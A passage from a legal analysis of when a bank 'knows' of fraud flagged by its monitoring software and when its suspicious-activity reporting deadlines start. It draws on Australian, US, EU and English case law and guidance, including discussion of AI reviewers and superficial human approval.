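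The Federal Court of Australia took the D.C. Circuit's side in *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Kojic* (2016). Marija Kojic and her husband, both experienced property developers, paid about $436,000 for a half share in land that an associate's company was buying. The bank lent the company part of the price, and its mortgage over the land secured all of the company's debts, not only that loan. The bank's manager for the Kojics knew that they were paying for half the land, and its manager for the associate knew the terms of the mortgage, but the two did not discuss the transaction with each other. The bank later took possession of the land and sold it. The trial judge had combined the two managers' knowledge, held that the bank had acted unconscionably and awarded the Kojics about $637,000.

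All three appeal judges disagreed. They thought that even the combined knowledge did not show that the bank knew the Kojics had misunderstood the mortgage, and that the trial judge should not have combined it anyway. Justice Edelman found it hard to see how a company, which can only act through people, could behave unconscionably when none of those people had. He was also troubled that a company might be liable for a problem it could have done little or nothing to prevent. When he asked what the bank should have done differently, the Kojics' barrister suggested that it should have had a single manager deal with the whole transaction, which would have meant reorganizing the bank. Edelman added that companies sometimes ought to keep information in separate places, for instance because it is confidential.

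Chief Justice Allsop did say that, under some laws, a court might be able to combine two employees' knowledge if one had both a duty and an opportunity to tell the other. The Kojics had accepted that neither manager had such a duty.

### Two clerks and one monitor

On a strict reading of the collective knowledge doctrine, the monitor does not change what the bank knows, because the doctrine adds up what employees know and the monitor is not an employee. If a court adds the two clerks' knowledge together, the bank knew both addresses as soon as the second clerk learned hers, which might have been a year before day 0. If the court does not, the match makes no difference, because there is still no employee who knows both addresses. The doctrine may not count the officer's messages to the supplier, because no honest employee had read them.

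Dating the bank's knowledge to a year before day 0 would be harsh, and it also suggests that adding up what the clerks know leaves something out. Even one person can know two facts without connecting them. Many people know that Cicero was consul in 63 BC and that Augustus was born in 63 BC, but have never noticed that Augustus was born during Cicero's consulship. Adding the clerks' knowledge together gives the bank both addresses, but somebody still has to notice that they are the same.

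The regulator answers that the monitor did that on day 0. Much of the case against adding up knowledge is that it is unfair to companies whose information is scattered. Once the monitor has compared the records and put the result in a queue, the bank can no longer say that nobody could have been expected to make the connection. Edelman's question about what the bank should have done differently now has an easy answer: it should have read the alert. His worry about confidentiality is weaker too, since the monitor can compare two addresses without showing the personnel file to the payments clerk. The bank also can't blame timid middle managers for losing the information, because the monitor took it straight from the records.

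This is a good answer to the excuse that the information was scattered, but the bank may still not have known. The match makes the bank look careless for leaving the alert unread, which helps a regulator a great deal under a trigger such as "reason to suspect", but it doesn't show that anyone at the bank suspected the officer.

| Step in the regulator's argument | First Circuit | D.C. Circuit | Federal Court of Australia |
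|---|---|---|---|
| Add the payments clerk's knowledge to the personnel clerk's | Probably yes, although the jury in its case added up knowledge of a legal rule | No, at least under the False Claims Act | No, except perhaps where one clerk had a duty and an opportunity to tell the other |
| Count the monitor's match as the bank's knowledge before anyone reads it | Its reasoning doesn't go this far, because it adds up what employees know | No | Nothing in the judgments supports this |
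| Use the bank's poor handling of alerts as evidence of fault | Yes, if it amounts to flagrant indifference | Yes, if it amounts to recklessness or deliberate ignorance | The judges did not have to decide this |

The bank should not rely too heavily on the two refusals. The False Claims Act is about fraud and the Australian statute was about conduct contrary to good conscience, so the judges in both cases were reluctant to combine innocent states of mind into a guilty one. A duty to report crime can arise without anyone at the bank having behaved badly. *Bank of New England* is the only one of the three cases about a duty to report, and the judges there allowed employees' knowledge to be added together.

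Allsop's possible exception might also apply to some banks. Suppose the bank's purchasing rules required the payments clerk to check every new supplier's address with the personnel department. She would have had a duty and an opportunity to discover the match, and a court could perhaps treat the bank as knowing of it from the day she should have asked. If the bank bought the monitor because none of its employees was responsible for such checks, the exception would not help the regulator.

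### Databases as part of the company's mind

Some scholars would look beyond employees when deciding what a company knows. They start from a 1998 proposal by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a mind can include things outside the head. In their example, Otto has a failing memory and writes useful facts in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto already believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as someone with a good memory believes it before recalling it.

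The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis has applied this idea to companies in his work on the "extended corporate mind". As Perrier summarizes the argument, a company's servers, databases and algorithms are parts of its mind and not merely its tools, so the company knows what they contain. On this view, the bank would know the officer's address from its personnel database, even if no clerk knew it, and would know of the match on day 0.

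The comparison with Otto helps the regulator less than it first appears to. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his mind partly because he automatically accepts what is in it. The bank, however, has analysts review its alerts because some are wrong. An alert awaiting review is more like a note in a stranger's handwriting that Otto finds in the notebook and means to check.

A bank can give this answer only if it actually checks. If its software blocks every payment with a score above 0.95, and staff never review those cases, the bank relies on the scores much as Otto relies on his notebook. That case is also closer to Diamantis's subject, companies that use AI to break the law. A company whose pricing software fixes prices has acted on the software's output, whereas the bank did nothing with the alert in the first two weeks.

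### What a company's practices reveal

In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, the Australian scholar Elise Bant (2025) explains a theory she calls systems intentionality, which holds that a company's everyday systems, policies and practices both reveal and constitute its state of mind. On this theory, a court can decide what a company intended or knew by interpreting how it operates, without first finding a guilty individual.

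Judges of the High Court of Australia took up this approach in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college offered vocational courses that students paid for with government loans, and it knew that some people might enrol unwittingly or on unsuitable courses. Its enrolment process had safeguards against this, but the college removed them. People whom the safeguards might have caught were then still enrolled on the date when the college could claim their fees from the government. According to *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, a note by the law firm Sparke Helmore, the court held unanimously that the college had acted unconscionably and that its chief executive was liable as an accessory.

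The seven judges agreed on the result, but fewer endorsed the theory. Justice Gordon wrote that "[c]orporations 'think' and act through systems", and Justice Edelman separately developed what he called systems liability. Bant thinks it is arguable that two more judges, Steward and Beech-Jones, endorsed Gordon's analysis. The legal scholar Cheong also counts these two as supporters. He contrasts the decision with English law, which he thinks has no stable way of dealing with fault spread across an organization. *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (Bant 2024), an article for general readers published soon after the judgment, presented the theory as the court's own finding. In her later article, Bant is more careful and accepts that the endorsement was partial and limited by the issues in the case.

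Edelman had also written the fullest judgment in *Kojic* against combining different people's knowledge. The two positions are compatible because the cases differed. In *Kojic*, the trial judge tried to build a guilty state of mind from what two blameless managers knew. The college had changed its own process despite a known risk, so the judges could see its attitude in the process itself.

Systems intentionality seems better suited to general attitudes than to particular suspicions. If alerts about junior staff reach an analyst within a day and alerts about executives wait for a month, a court could infer that the bank is willing to let its executives escape scrutiny. A court would find it harder to infer from any practice that the bank suspected this officer of owning this supplier. A regulator would need to find a practice that settles individual cases in advance, such as a policy of treating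 every score above 0.80 as suspicious. The invented bank has no such policy and treats an alert as an open question until an analyst has answered it.

However, Bant's theory is about what a company actually does, whatever its manuals prescribe. If the bank's records showed that analysts spend 40 seconds on each alert above 0.80 and report 99% of them, the review would look like a formality, and the regulator could argue that in practice the bank treats the alert itself as the suspicion. Under this theory, a bank that wants to rely on its human review needs evidence that the reviewers sometimes disagree with the monitor.

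The Australian Criminal Code already allows courts to consider a company as a whole. Under section 12.3, a prosecutor can prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that it expressly or tacitly authorized or permitted the offence. This can include proving that a corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture here means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice across the company or in the part of it where the offence happened.

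If managers at an Australian bank regularly told analysts to leave alerts about executives alone, a prosecutor could argue that the bank's culture tolerated breaches. But it is not obvious how a culture could establish that the bank knew a specific fact, such as who owned the supplier, even though the section lists knowledge. The section also applies only to criminal offences, and the Australian duty to report suspicious matters carries a civil penalty.

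The next section of the Code, on negligence, expressly allows a court to add together the conduct of any number of employees. A prosecutor can point to the company's failure to provide adequate systems for getting relevant information to the right people, and an unread alert is a good example. The drafters wrote a rule for adding employees' conduct together for negligence but not for knowledge. That gives the bank another argument that Australian courts should not add together what different employees know without a clear instruction from Parliament.

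### Perrier's measure of what a company knows

Perrier offers a number where the other writers offer a theory. His measure scores how well a company can establish a given fact, based on how quickly and how reliably its systems can do so. He divides a search into three stages, each with its own error rate. The system may miss relevant records or retrieve the wrong ones. A language model may then misstate what the records show. Finally, the check on the result may accept something false or reject something true. If the three kinds of error are independent of one another, the total error rate is:

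total error = 1 − (1 − retrieval error) × (1 − generation error) × (1 − verification error)

Suppose that the rates at the bank are 5%, 2% and 10%:

1 − (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90) = 1 − 0.838 = 16.2%

The total is a little less than 17%, the sum of the three rates, because a search that goes wrong at two stages counts as one failure.

For speed, Perrier compares the time that the search takes with a reference time chosen for the context. If the search takes 10 seconds and the reference time is 60 seconds, the speed factor is:

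1 ÷ (1 + 10/60) = 0.857

The score is the speed factor multiplied by the chance of avoiding error:

0.857 × 0.838 = 0.72

If the company has several ways to establish the fact, the highest score counts. The company "knows" the fact if that score reaches a threshold, which depends on the legal standard and the stakes. In the example, the bank knows that the officer owns the supplier if the threshold is 0.7, but not if it is 0.8.

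Perrier does not say who should set the threshold. He suggests that future research could derive thresholds from regulators' guidance and enforcement practice, but he chose 0.7 himself, for a simulation in which two invented firms searched 62 made-up documents. In one test, the firm with old software found the right answer in 5.9 seconds but scored 0.63, below the threshold, and so did not "know" the answer. The firm with modern software took about 2 seconds and scored 0.83. It is hard to believe that a company can look something up correctly and still not know it because the search was less than two seconds too slow.

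The reference time, which was evidently about 10 seconds in the simulation, matters as much as the threshold. If the bank used a reference time of a day instead of a minute, which seems reasonable for a duty with a 30-day deadline, its speed factor would be almost 1 and its score would rise to 0.84. The bank would then count as knowing about the officer even at the higher threshold, although its software and evidence had not changed.

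Perrier also recommends a cautious estimate of each error rate, to allow for the limits of testing. Suppose the bank measured its 10% verification error on 500 test cases. Under his formula, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 15.5%. If that figure is used and the other two rates stay the same, the score falls to 0.67, and the bank no longer counts as knowing at a threshold of 0.7. With 5,000 test cases, the cautious estimate would be 11.7% and the score just over 0.70. Testing less could therefore keep the bank below the threshold for knowledge. Perrier would treat inadequate testing as possible evidence of negligence or recklessness, but that does not help a regulator whose case depends on a duty that begins only when the bank knows.

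A more basic difficulty is that the formula includes the quality of a search but not its result. In Perrier's example of the medical device maker, monitoring shows that too many devices are failing, and he says this gives a low score to the claim that they are safe. But under his formula, a fast and reliable search scores highly whatever it finds. A court can use the score to decide how far to trust the answer, but it still needs to look at the answer separately.

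Even then, the error rate may be the wrong measure for an alert, because wrongful payments are so rare. If the bank's system is wrong about 16.2% of both innocent and wrongful payments, and one payment in a thousand is wrongful, a flagged payment has only about a 0.5% chance of being wrongful. Yet the bank would pass the 0.7 threshold for knowing that the payment was wrongful. To avoid this, the bank would have to use the share of its alerts that turn out to be wrong, which is often much higher.

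According to Perrier, a company has actual knowledge only if it has carried out a sufficiently good search. If it could easily have done so but didn't, he treats it as having constructive knowledge, meaning the law holds it responsible as if it had known. On this account, the bank had at most constructive knowledge of the address match before day 0, and may have had actual knowledge once the monitor made the comparison.

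Constructive knowledge of this kind could be almost unlimited. A bank with 20,000 employees and 5,000 suppliers could compare 100 million pairs of employee and supplier addresses, and its software could check any one pair in well under a second. It would be strange to hold the bank responsible for knowing whether each pair matched when nobody had a reason to ask. A court would also need a test of which questions a careful bank would have asked, and the formula does not provide one.

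The wording of many laws also suggests that a company does not know a fact merely because it could find it. The New Zealand statute in *Meridian* covered buyers who knew, or ought to have known, about their shareholdings. The American health-data rule covers breaches that an organization would have discovered with reasonable diligence. If companies already counted as knowing every fact they could easily find, legislators would have had little reason to add those words.

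## When the reporting deadline starts to run

The rules on deadlines have their own starting point, so establishing what the bank knew on each day would not be enough to determine when its report was due. American regulators have explained that starting point for banks in some detail, and their explanation favours the bank.

A US bank must report within 30 calendar days of the "initial detection of facts that may constitute a basis for filing". The 30 days begin only when the bank has carried out an appropriate review and determined that the transaction is suspicious. FFIEC tells bank examiners that software highlighting a transaction does not count as initial detection, even though the quoted words, read literally, could cover day 0, when the monitor had already picked out facts that might well justify a report. The bank needs time to rule out explanations such as an inheritance, a gift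 or the sale of a house, which can make an account look unusual.

On this reading, the 30-day period starts when the second analyst reaches her conclusion on day 30, so the report about the chief operating officer is due on day 60. If the alert had started the period, the report would have been due on day 30. A bank that cannot identify a suspect has 60 days instead of 30, but the longer period does not apply here because the alert names the officer. If the officer is still approving payments and the matter needs immediate attention, the bank must telephone law enforcement at once and still file the report on time.

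### Having reason to suspect and reaching a conclusion

A regulator who wanted an earlier date could quote another sentence from the same part of the manual, under which time starts once the bank knows of suspicious activity or has reason to suspect it, whether from its review or in some other way. The bank arguably had reason to suspect the officer on day 0, when the evidence reached its queue. Starting the period then is hard to reconcile with waiting for a determination on day 30.

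FFIEC took the sentence about reason to suspect from guidance published in October 2000, and the sentence about a determination from guidance published in May 2006. Banks kept asking what initial detection meant, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that receives the reports, answered them in 2008 with *Date of "Initial Detection" and the 30-Day SAR Clock*. The article repeats the older sentence but adds a few words, so that time starts when the bank "reaches the conclusion that it knows, or has reason to suspect". With those words, the start depends on what the bank has decided rather than on an objective test.

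The later guidance probably states the regulators' position better, although the manual still has the older wording beside it. None of this guidance can change the regulation, which refers to facts that "may" justify a report and does not mention a determination. But regulators have told banks since 2006 that a software flag does not start the period, so they would find it hard to penalize a bank for relying on that.

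A bank could therefore owe a report whose deadline never arrives. If the documents give the bank reason to suspect the officer, it must report him, but the 30 days do not begin until someone makes a determination. Regulators address this by requiring the bank to finish its review within a reasonable period.

### Three worked examples

FinCEN gives three examples of when the 30 days begin. In one, a customer deposits $9,900 in cash on each of two business days. On the third day a teller tells an analyst, who concludes that the customer is probably structuring. Structuring means splitting up cash transactions to avoid the report that banks must make on amounts over $10,000. The analyst passes the matter to an investigator with a note that the deposits are suspicious. The 30 days begin when the analyst reaches her conclusion, even though the investigator has not yet looked at the file.

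In another example, an import and export business suddenly begins to send and receive large transfers involving high-risk countries. The bank's software alerts a compliance officer, but the business is complicated and the officer cannot tell whether the transfers are suspicious. An investigator researches them for ten days and concludes that they have no apparent lawful purpose. The 30 days start on the day of that conclusion.

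In the remaining example, a customer buys money orders at several places in one city on the same day. The software raises an alert the next day, and an assistant refers it to the compliance officer. A few days into the review, the officer finds more transactions of the same kind but still can't decide whether the activity is suspicious. A week later, the customer sends money to a high-risk country and says something alarming to a member of staff. The officer then decides the activity is suspicious, and the 30 days run from the date of that decision.

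In these examples, the deadline runs from the day someone reaches a conclusion, whatever their rank. If the first analyst opened the alert about the chief operating officer on day 14, decided that the payments looked corrupt and wrote that in her referral, the report would be due on day 44. If she merely could not rule fraud out, the deadline would still run from day 30. FFIEC expects an individual or a committee to make the final decision on whether to file, but waiting for a committee would not give the bank more time. If the committee first discussed the matter on day 45, the logic of the structuring example would leave the bank 15 days to file, because the second analyst had already made a determination on day 30.

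In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal bank regulators jointly issued *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). The answers restate the 30-day and 60-day periods and expressly leave existing requirements unchanged. They do weaken the structuring example, because deposits close to $10,000 are no longer enough by themselves to require a report. An analyst would now want some further sign that the customer was avoiding the rules. The example's point about timing still holds. FFIEC's manual now refers examiners to the 2025 answers on several topics, including reports about continuing activity, but keeps its own text on when the first report is due.

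The 2025 answers also confirm that a bank need not record why it decided against filing a report. But if the first analyst left no note on day 14, the bank will find it harder to show that she reached no conclusion that day, and a regulator may suggest that she did.

### A queue of 90 days

The FFIEC recommends a quick review but sets no time limit. How long a review can reasonably take depends on the facts and on how well the bank's process works. The "key factor" is that the bank has adequate procedures, documents them and follows them.

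Suppose the bank's queue is 90 days long. An analyst opens the alert on day 90 and judges it suspicious that afternoon. The bank files its report on day 120, which meets the 30-day deadline but is four months after its software identified the officer.

Procedures must be "adequate" as well as "documented and followed", so it is not enough for the bank to show that its written procedures allow 90 days and that it followed them. FFIEC also expects a bank to have enough staff for its volume of transactions. FinCEN accepts that a reasonable review may take an extended period, but nobody was reviewing this alert for the first 89 days. In FinCEN's own examples, even the complicated import business took only ten days to research. A 90-day wait is also three times the 30-day filing period, so it is unlikely that the deadline was meant to allow it.

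A queue this long usually builds up slowly. If the monitor raises 100 alerts a day and the analysts can review 90, the backlog grows by 10 a day. A new alert waits 90 days once 8,100 alerts are ahead of it (8,100 ÷ 90 = 90), and the backlog takes 810 days to reach that size. Managers would have had more than two years to notice that they needed one or two more analysts.

An average wait also does not show the order in which analysts review alerts. If they review the highest scores first, an alert with a score of 0.83 might wait two days while a weak one waits six months. The bank could defend that order much more easily than order of arrival, which would leave the evidence against the chief operating officer behind thousands of alerts that are probably false.

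### Three business days in Australia

Australian banks have far less time to report a suspicion. According to AUSTRAC, a bank must report within 24 hours of forming a suspicion about terrorism financing, and within three business days after the day it forms most other suspicions. The report must state when the bank formed its suspicion on reasonable grounds.

The regulator has been less consistent about checks made after an alert. In its December 2025 reference guide, AUSTRAC counted time from when "the appropriate person" had completed the checks and a suspicion had been formed. A bank could take that to mean that time does not start until it has finished enhanced due diligence, the additional checks on a customer who has attracted attention. Under stricter guidance that AUSTRAC updated in March 2026, a bank that already has a suspicion on reasonable grounds must not delay its report to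 complete those checks. The checks can therefore postpone the deadline only while the bank still needs them to decide whether it has reasonable grounds.

Before that point, the 2026 guidance requires banks to review alerts promptly, starting with the riskier ones, and to decide whether there are reasonable grounds "as soon as practical". Australia, like the United States, therefore sets an exact deadline only after the decision. But an Australian bank then has just three days to file, so filing early cannot make up for a slow review. The reference guide describes a report lodged six months after the suspicious activity. By then the customer had long since closed the account, and the police could not easily trace the person they wanted.

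The table shows when the bank's report would be due if day 0 is a Monday and there are no public holidays. The middle row assumes that the first analyst formed a suspicion on good grounds when she opened the alert.

| Event that starts the period | Day | US report due | Australian report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises the alert | 0 | Day 30 | Not yet, because nobody suspects anything |
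| The first analyst suspects the officer | 14 | Day 44 | Day 17 |
| The second analyst makes a determination | 30 | Day 60 | Day 35 |

English law sets no fixed number of days for reporting. Under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act, a person must disclose as soon as is practicable after the information "comes to him", so the period begins when the person receives the information, not when someone makes a decision about it. But even if an alert assigned to a named analyst came to her on day 0, it would hardly have been practicable for her to report it before reading it.

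### A spreadsheet of 900 claims

American health care law offers a more helpful precedent for regulators who want an early starting date. A hospital overpaid by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, must report and return the excess within 60 days of having "identified" the overpayment. In *Kane v. Healthfirst* (2015), a federal district court in New York had to decide what "identified" meant.

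According to the complaint, a software error at an insurer, Healthfirst, led hospitals in the Continuum network to bill Medicaid for money it did not owe. New York State's comptroller noticed some of the wrong claims, and Continuum asked an employee, Robert Kane, to find the rest. In February 2011 he emailed managers a spreadsheet, drawn from the hospitals' billing data, of about 900 claims that contained the faulty code. He told them that confirming which had been overpaid would take more work. Continuum dismissed him four days later and took about two years to repay the money. Roughly half of the claims on his list turned out to have been billed correctly.

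Continuum argued that it had not identified any overpayment until it knew for certain that one existed. Judge Edgardo Ramos disagreed and let the case continue. He held that a hospital has identified an overpayment once it is on notice that it may have received one, since otherwise it could keep the money for as long as it avoided checking. He accepted that this standard was demanding, because 60 days might pass while an honest hospital was still checking a list of possible overpayments. But the False Claims Act penalizes only those who knowingly conceal a debt to the government or knowingly and improperly avoid it, so he thought a diligent hospital was unlikely to be penalized.

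Kane's case gives little support to an argument that time started on day 0, even though the bank's monitor is more reliable than Kane's list was. The monitor's alerts at this score are right about 83% of the time, and if notice of a possible overpayment is enough to start the period, notice of a probable fraud might seem to be enough too. But Kane was a person who had prepared the list and told his managers about it, and the closest equivalent at the bank is the first analyst opening the alert on day 14. Bank regulators have also explained what initial detection means, whereas Judge Ramos had no final regulation defining "identified" for Medicaid.

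The government has since moved away from this approach for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Under its regulation until the end of 2024, a provider had identified an overpayment if it should have found it through reasonable diligence. Since January 2025, the provider must have acted "knowingly" as defined in the False Claims Act, which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. Carelessly failing to open a spreadsheet would no longer start the 60 days, though deliberately leaving it unopened might. The change does not overrule *Kane*, which concerned Medicaid and interpreted the statute directly, but it makes the decision a weaker model for other reporting duties.

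The new Medicare rule also sets a time limit for review, which the bank regulators have avoided doing. A provider that has identified one overpayment can suspend the deadline for up to 180 days while it investigates in good faith whether there are related ones. The suspension is only for providers who are investigating, so a similar rule for banks would not cover an alert left unopened in a 90-day queue.

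### When software reviews the alert

In all of FinCEN's examples, a person makes the determination. Suppose the bank instead installs a second system, an AI reviewer, to read each alert and look up the supplier and the customer. The reviewer then either closes the alert or sends it to an analyst with a written recommendation to report.

Such a system could cut the 90-day queue to about six days. The cruder monitor produced 5,085 alerts, of which 90 were right. If the AI reviewer closes 95% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones, analysts have 331 left to read, 81 true and about 250 false. But the system also closes nine true alerts, a tenth of the wrongdoing that the monitor had found. Its record still looks excellent because those nine are only 0.2% of everything it closes.

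FFIEC's guidance requires an appropriate review and a determination but doesn't specify who or what must carry them out. American regulators have approved reports without human review in one simple case. A bank asked the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency whether it could report possible structuring based on an alert alone, with software writing the narrative, and the OCC's *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019) allowed this within limits. The bank would send an alert to a human investigator if, for example, it had reported the customer before or the customer had moved money to or from certain high-risk countries at about the same time. Staff would also check a sample of the automated reports after filing. The bank planned to file generally within 30 days of the alert, so its timing did not depend on any later determination.

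The OCC reasoned that a run of deposits just below the reporting threshold may itself be an objective reason to suspect structuring, while a departure from a customer's usual behaviour might need human judgment. The alert about the chief operating officer, which is based on invoices, messages and a shared phone number, is much more like the second case. The letter interprets the OCC's own regulation and does not represent FinCEN's position, though FinCEN's 2025 answers do not change it.

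The letter approves software that files reports but does not discuss software that closes alerts. There is good reason to treat these differently. A wrongly filed report gives investigators one they didn't need and may put a customer under unfair suspicion, but when software wrongly closes an alert, the matter may never be reviewed again.

### An approval that adds nothing

Suppose the AI reviewer writes a note on day 0 recommending a report on the chief operating officer, and the second analyst approves it on day 30. If she examined the evidence and could have disagreed, she made the determination on day 30. But if she approves every recommendation after a few seconds, a regulator could argue that the bank had in effect left the determination to the software, which made it on day 0. The report would then have been due on day 30.

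A federal court in New York considered a human review of this quality in May 2026, in a case unrelated to reporting duties. In April 2025, officials of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had cancelled more than 1,400 grants made by the National Endowment for the Humanities. One official, Justin Fox, had pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He did not define the term and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to restore a house in Albany from the Dutch colonial period, on the grounds that the work would celebrate the period's architecture and culture.

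The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination between viewpoints. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) rejected this argument. She reasoned that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and that ChatGPT was its "chosen instrument". She found no evidence that the officials had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons, and the government could not point to one grant that Fox had saved because he disagreed with those reasons. She therefore refused to treat ChatGPT and the government as separate actors "for constitutional purposes".

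The law firm Sidley's *When "The Devil Made Me Do It" Is Not a Defense* says that nominal human involvement may give companies only limited protection if the review is superficial. That is sensible advice, but the ruling gives a regulator limited help on timing. McMahon was deciding whether the government was responsible, under the constitutional rules on free speech and equal treatment, for cancellations it had already carried out. She did not have to decide when anyone had known or suspected anything. Fox and his colleague had also acted on ChatGPT's answers, while the bank did nothing with the recommendation for 30 days. To date the determination to day 0, a regulator would have to show that the bank had accepted the software's conclusions in advance, for instance by having a settled practice of approving them all.

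An analyst's record of constant agreement with the AI reviewer is only sometimes good evidence that she approves its recommendations without checking them. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, a careful analyst who can recognize the errors should reject about five in every hundred. The chance that she would find nothing to reject in a hundred is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%, so a perfect record of agreement suggests that she isn't checking. If only 0.5% are wrong, the chance is about 61%, and the same record is only weak evidence that she isn't checking. The bank could test this by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to her queue.

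The ruling is more useful against a bank whose AI reviewer wrongly closes the alert. If the reviewer closes it on day 1 and nobody looks again, no one has determined that the payments are suspicious, so on FFIEC's approach the 30 days never start. A regulator would do better to argue that the bank had reason to suspect the officer and failed to report him at all. The bank would struggle to blame the software, since the bank chose it and assigned it the review.

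The bank's best reply would come from FFIEC, which tells examiners not to criticize a bank for failing to report if it has an established process and followed it, unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. FFIEC calls the decision to report "an inherently subjective judgment", but it had in mind people who had researched the matter thoroughly. It is unclear whether a program's judgment deserves the same tolerance. Even if it does, failing to report a fraud by one of the bank's most senior executives might count as significant. And if the bank treats the software's decision to close one alert as its own determination, it can't easily avoid doing the same when the software concludes that another is suspicious.

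### The European rule on human intervention

The European Union's new law on money laundering applies to banks from 10 July 2027. Its *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) allows banks to use AI systems to make decisions, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to start, refuse or continue a relationship with a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.

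That list does not include decisions about reporting. The omission is hard to treat as an oversight, because the next paragraph of the article makes an exception for reports when it gives customers the right to an explanation of a decision and the right to challenge it. On this wording, a bank could let software decide whether to report the supplier, but a person would have to be involved if the bank then wanted to close the supplier's account. If closing an alert also moved a customer to a lower level of checks, a person would have to be involved in that step too.

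Article 76 also requires the AI system to use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer checks, and this condition may matter more to this bank. The data allowed probably includes the supplier's payments, because that chapter covers transaction monitoring, but probably not the chief operating officer's messages to the supplier. If the bank's AI reviewer had relied on those messages, the bank could not safely use Article 76 to justify an automated decision and would have to consider the GDPR's general limits on decisions made by software alone.

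The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) sets no deadline in days, but requires banks to report "promptly" when they know, suspect or have reasonable grounds to suspect that money comes from crime. They must assess transactions against any relevant information that they know or are "in possession of", which is broad enough to include an alert that nobody has opened. A bank that left such an alert in its queue for 90 days would struggle to show that it reported promptly.

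Draft EU guidelines may restrict the automated closing of alerts more than Article 76 does. In June 2026 the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, published draft guidelines on monitoring (AMLA 2026) for consultation until September, with a final version due by the end of the year. According to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, under the draft banks should assess alerts without undue delay and in order of risk, and should let software close an alert only if automated analysis shows no suspicious or unusual activity and no other significant sign of money laundering.

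That condition is partly circular, because the same software performs the analysis and decides whether to close the alert. But the word "unusual" still limits which alerts it can close. An AI reviewer might properly close an alert about a large deposit after matching it to the sale of the customer's house. It could not close the alert about the chief operating officer while his phone number was still on the supplier's invoices, even if it had generated an innocent explanation.

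## Alerts that no one read or acted on

If the alert about the chief operating officer waits in the queue for 90 days, the bank can truthfully say that nobody honest there suspected him, but it may still be liable. An American bank must report when it suspects a crime or has reason to suspect one, and the documents behind an unread alert may give it that reason. A court can also treat a company that deliberately avoids learning a fact as if it knew the fact. Banks have a separate duty to monitor their customers, and they can break it by leaving alerts unread even if nobody suspects anything. Regulators that have punished banks over their alerts have relied mainly on this duty.

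An objective trigger such as "reason to suspect" determines whether a report was due, but a US regulator must also prove a wilful breach to impose the heavier civil penalties in the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on money laundering. The maximum for a single negligent breach is $500 before adjustment for inflation. FinCEN counts recklessness as wilful in civil cases, so the bank's managers need not have meant to break the law. Managers who saw a monthly chart showing 8,100 alerts waiting for review and did nothing could well have been reckless. If a software fault hid one alert from everyone, the bank was probably negligent at most.

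### Wilful blindness

The US Supreme Court set out the modern American test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, copied a French company's deep fryer from one it had bought in Hong Kong, which carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The Court held that a person is wilfully blind only if they:

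1. believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists; and
2. take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

In a patent case against Pentalpha, the lower court asked only whether the company was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court thought that standard too easy to meet and applied a two-part test from criminal law instead. It held that Pentalpha's conduct was enough for a jury to find both parts met.

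An analyst who hasn't reached the alert meets neither condition. Her managers might meet the first, depending on what "a fact" means. Suppose they leave 100 of the cruder monitor's alerts unread, and each has a 1.8% chance of being right. If the alerts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is:

1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰ ≈ 84%

So the managers may well believe that some payment in the queue is probably wrongful without having any belief about the chief operating officer. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), a trademark case, the federal appeals court in New York held that this kind of general knowledge was not enough. eBay knew that people were selling counterfeit Tiffany jewellery on its site, but not which listings were fake. The bank's managers could make a similar argument, because a duty to report suspicious transactions also concerns particular transactions.

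The second condition is harder to prove from a backlog. A manager who refuses to hire analysts because they cost too much is careless, and perhaps reckless, but she is not trying to avoid learning about this officer. It would be different if she had heard a believable rumour about him and then had every alert naming an executive sent to a folder that nobody opens. English law on blind-eye knowledge would probably draw the same distinction.

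### Commonwealth Bank

AUSTRAC's case against Commonwealth Bank involved alerts that staff reviewed too slowly and alerts that the software never raised. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018), Justice Yates ordered the bank to pay A$700 million. Much of the detail about the case comes from the statement of agreed facts attached to Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018).

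The bank's software applied fixed rules to transactions and raised an alert when a transaction matched one. Analysts reviewed the alerts and passed doubtful ones to senior analysts, whose job included "forming suspicions" and submitting reports. Between 2012 and 2017 the team handled about 234,000 alerts, including some that employees had raised by hand, and filed more than 44,000 reports. The team filed roughly one report for every five alerts, so the bank did not treat an alert as a suspicion in itself.

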